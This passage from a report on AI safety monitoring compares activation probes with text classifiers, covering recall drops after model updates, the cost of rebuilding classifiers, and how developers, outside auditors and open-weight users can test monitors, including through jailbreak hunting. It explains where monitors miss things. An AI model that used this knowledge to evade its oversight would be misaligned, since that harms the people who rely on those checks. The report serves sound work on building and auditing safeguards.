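Duan's trained predictor also uses information such as the probe's original recall and the distance between the class means. When only 30% of the cases could be tested, it found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the simpler methods it was compared with. The predictor saves little work for monitors whose labels apply to prompts, because a developer can rerun all their tests automatically. It is more useful for deciding where to collect new behaviour labels or repeat adversarial testing.

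**Text classifiers** ignore the model's activations, so developers don't have to retrain them for each new model. They cost more to run and miss the same things as a fixed observer model. A probe for harmful exchanges on Claude Sonnet 4 let through only slightly more recorded jailbreaks than a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked best because they tended to make different mistakes. In an earlier comparison, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

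Text classifiers also need rebuilding when the developer changes what they should block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of such work. The company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In the company's tests, Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model after the update.

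Anthropic released Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology, because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. A developer could do the same with a new probe by starting with a low threshold and raising it as validation data arrive. Users would have to put up with the false alarms in the meantime.

### Who can do this work

A developer such as Google or Anthropic has the weights, real traffic and access to the model before release. It can spread the cost of a monitor over millions of users, so it may be able to afford even thousands of hours of testing, but it may not have time for them between releases.

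Outside auditors usually cannot read the activations of closed models, so they cannot build or inspect a probe on their own. They can still attack the complete system through text. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other methods. Anthropic also invites security researchers to submit jailbreaks that get around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

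An auditor could measure a probe's recall by keeping a secret set of labelled prompts and asking the developer to return the probe's score for each. The auditor would pay for the labels and the developer for the computing, but the auditor would have to trust the developer's scores. Bakker and Louizos suggest that probes moved between models could help develop monitors when access to models and data is restricted. An auditor could fit an anchored probe on open models, and the developer could run it without releasing any weights. The evidence comes only from open-weight models, where the results were uneven.

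Users of open-weight models have the access that auditors lack but usually have much smaller budgets. They can run a test like Duan's on modest hardware, since its models had only 2 and 7 billion parameters, and public sets such as XSTest provide labels on prompts. But many of them fine-tune the model, which is the kind of update that most often damages a probe. The original developer could help by publishing a probe and a labelled test set with each release. Users could then repeat the harmfulness test on their own versions, paying only for computing, but an error monitor would still need labels on each version's own answers. If 100 companies fine-tuned the same model and each collected 1,000 such labels, they would need 100,000 in total, about twice as many as the developer with four monitors and twelve releases a year would need.
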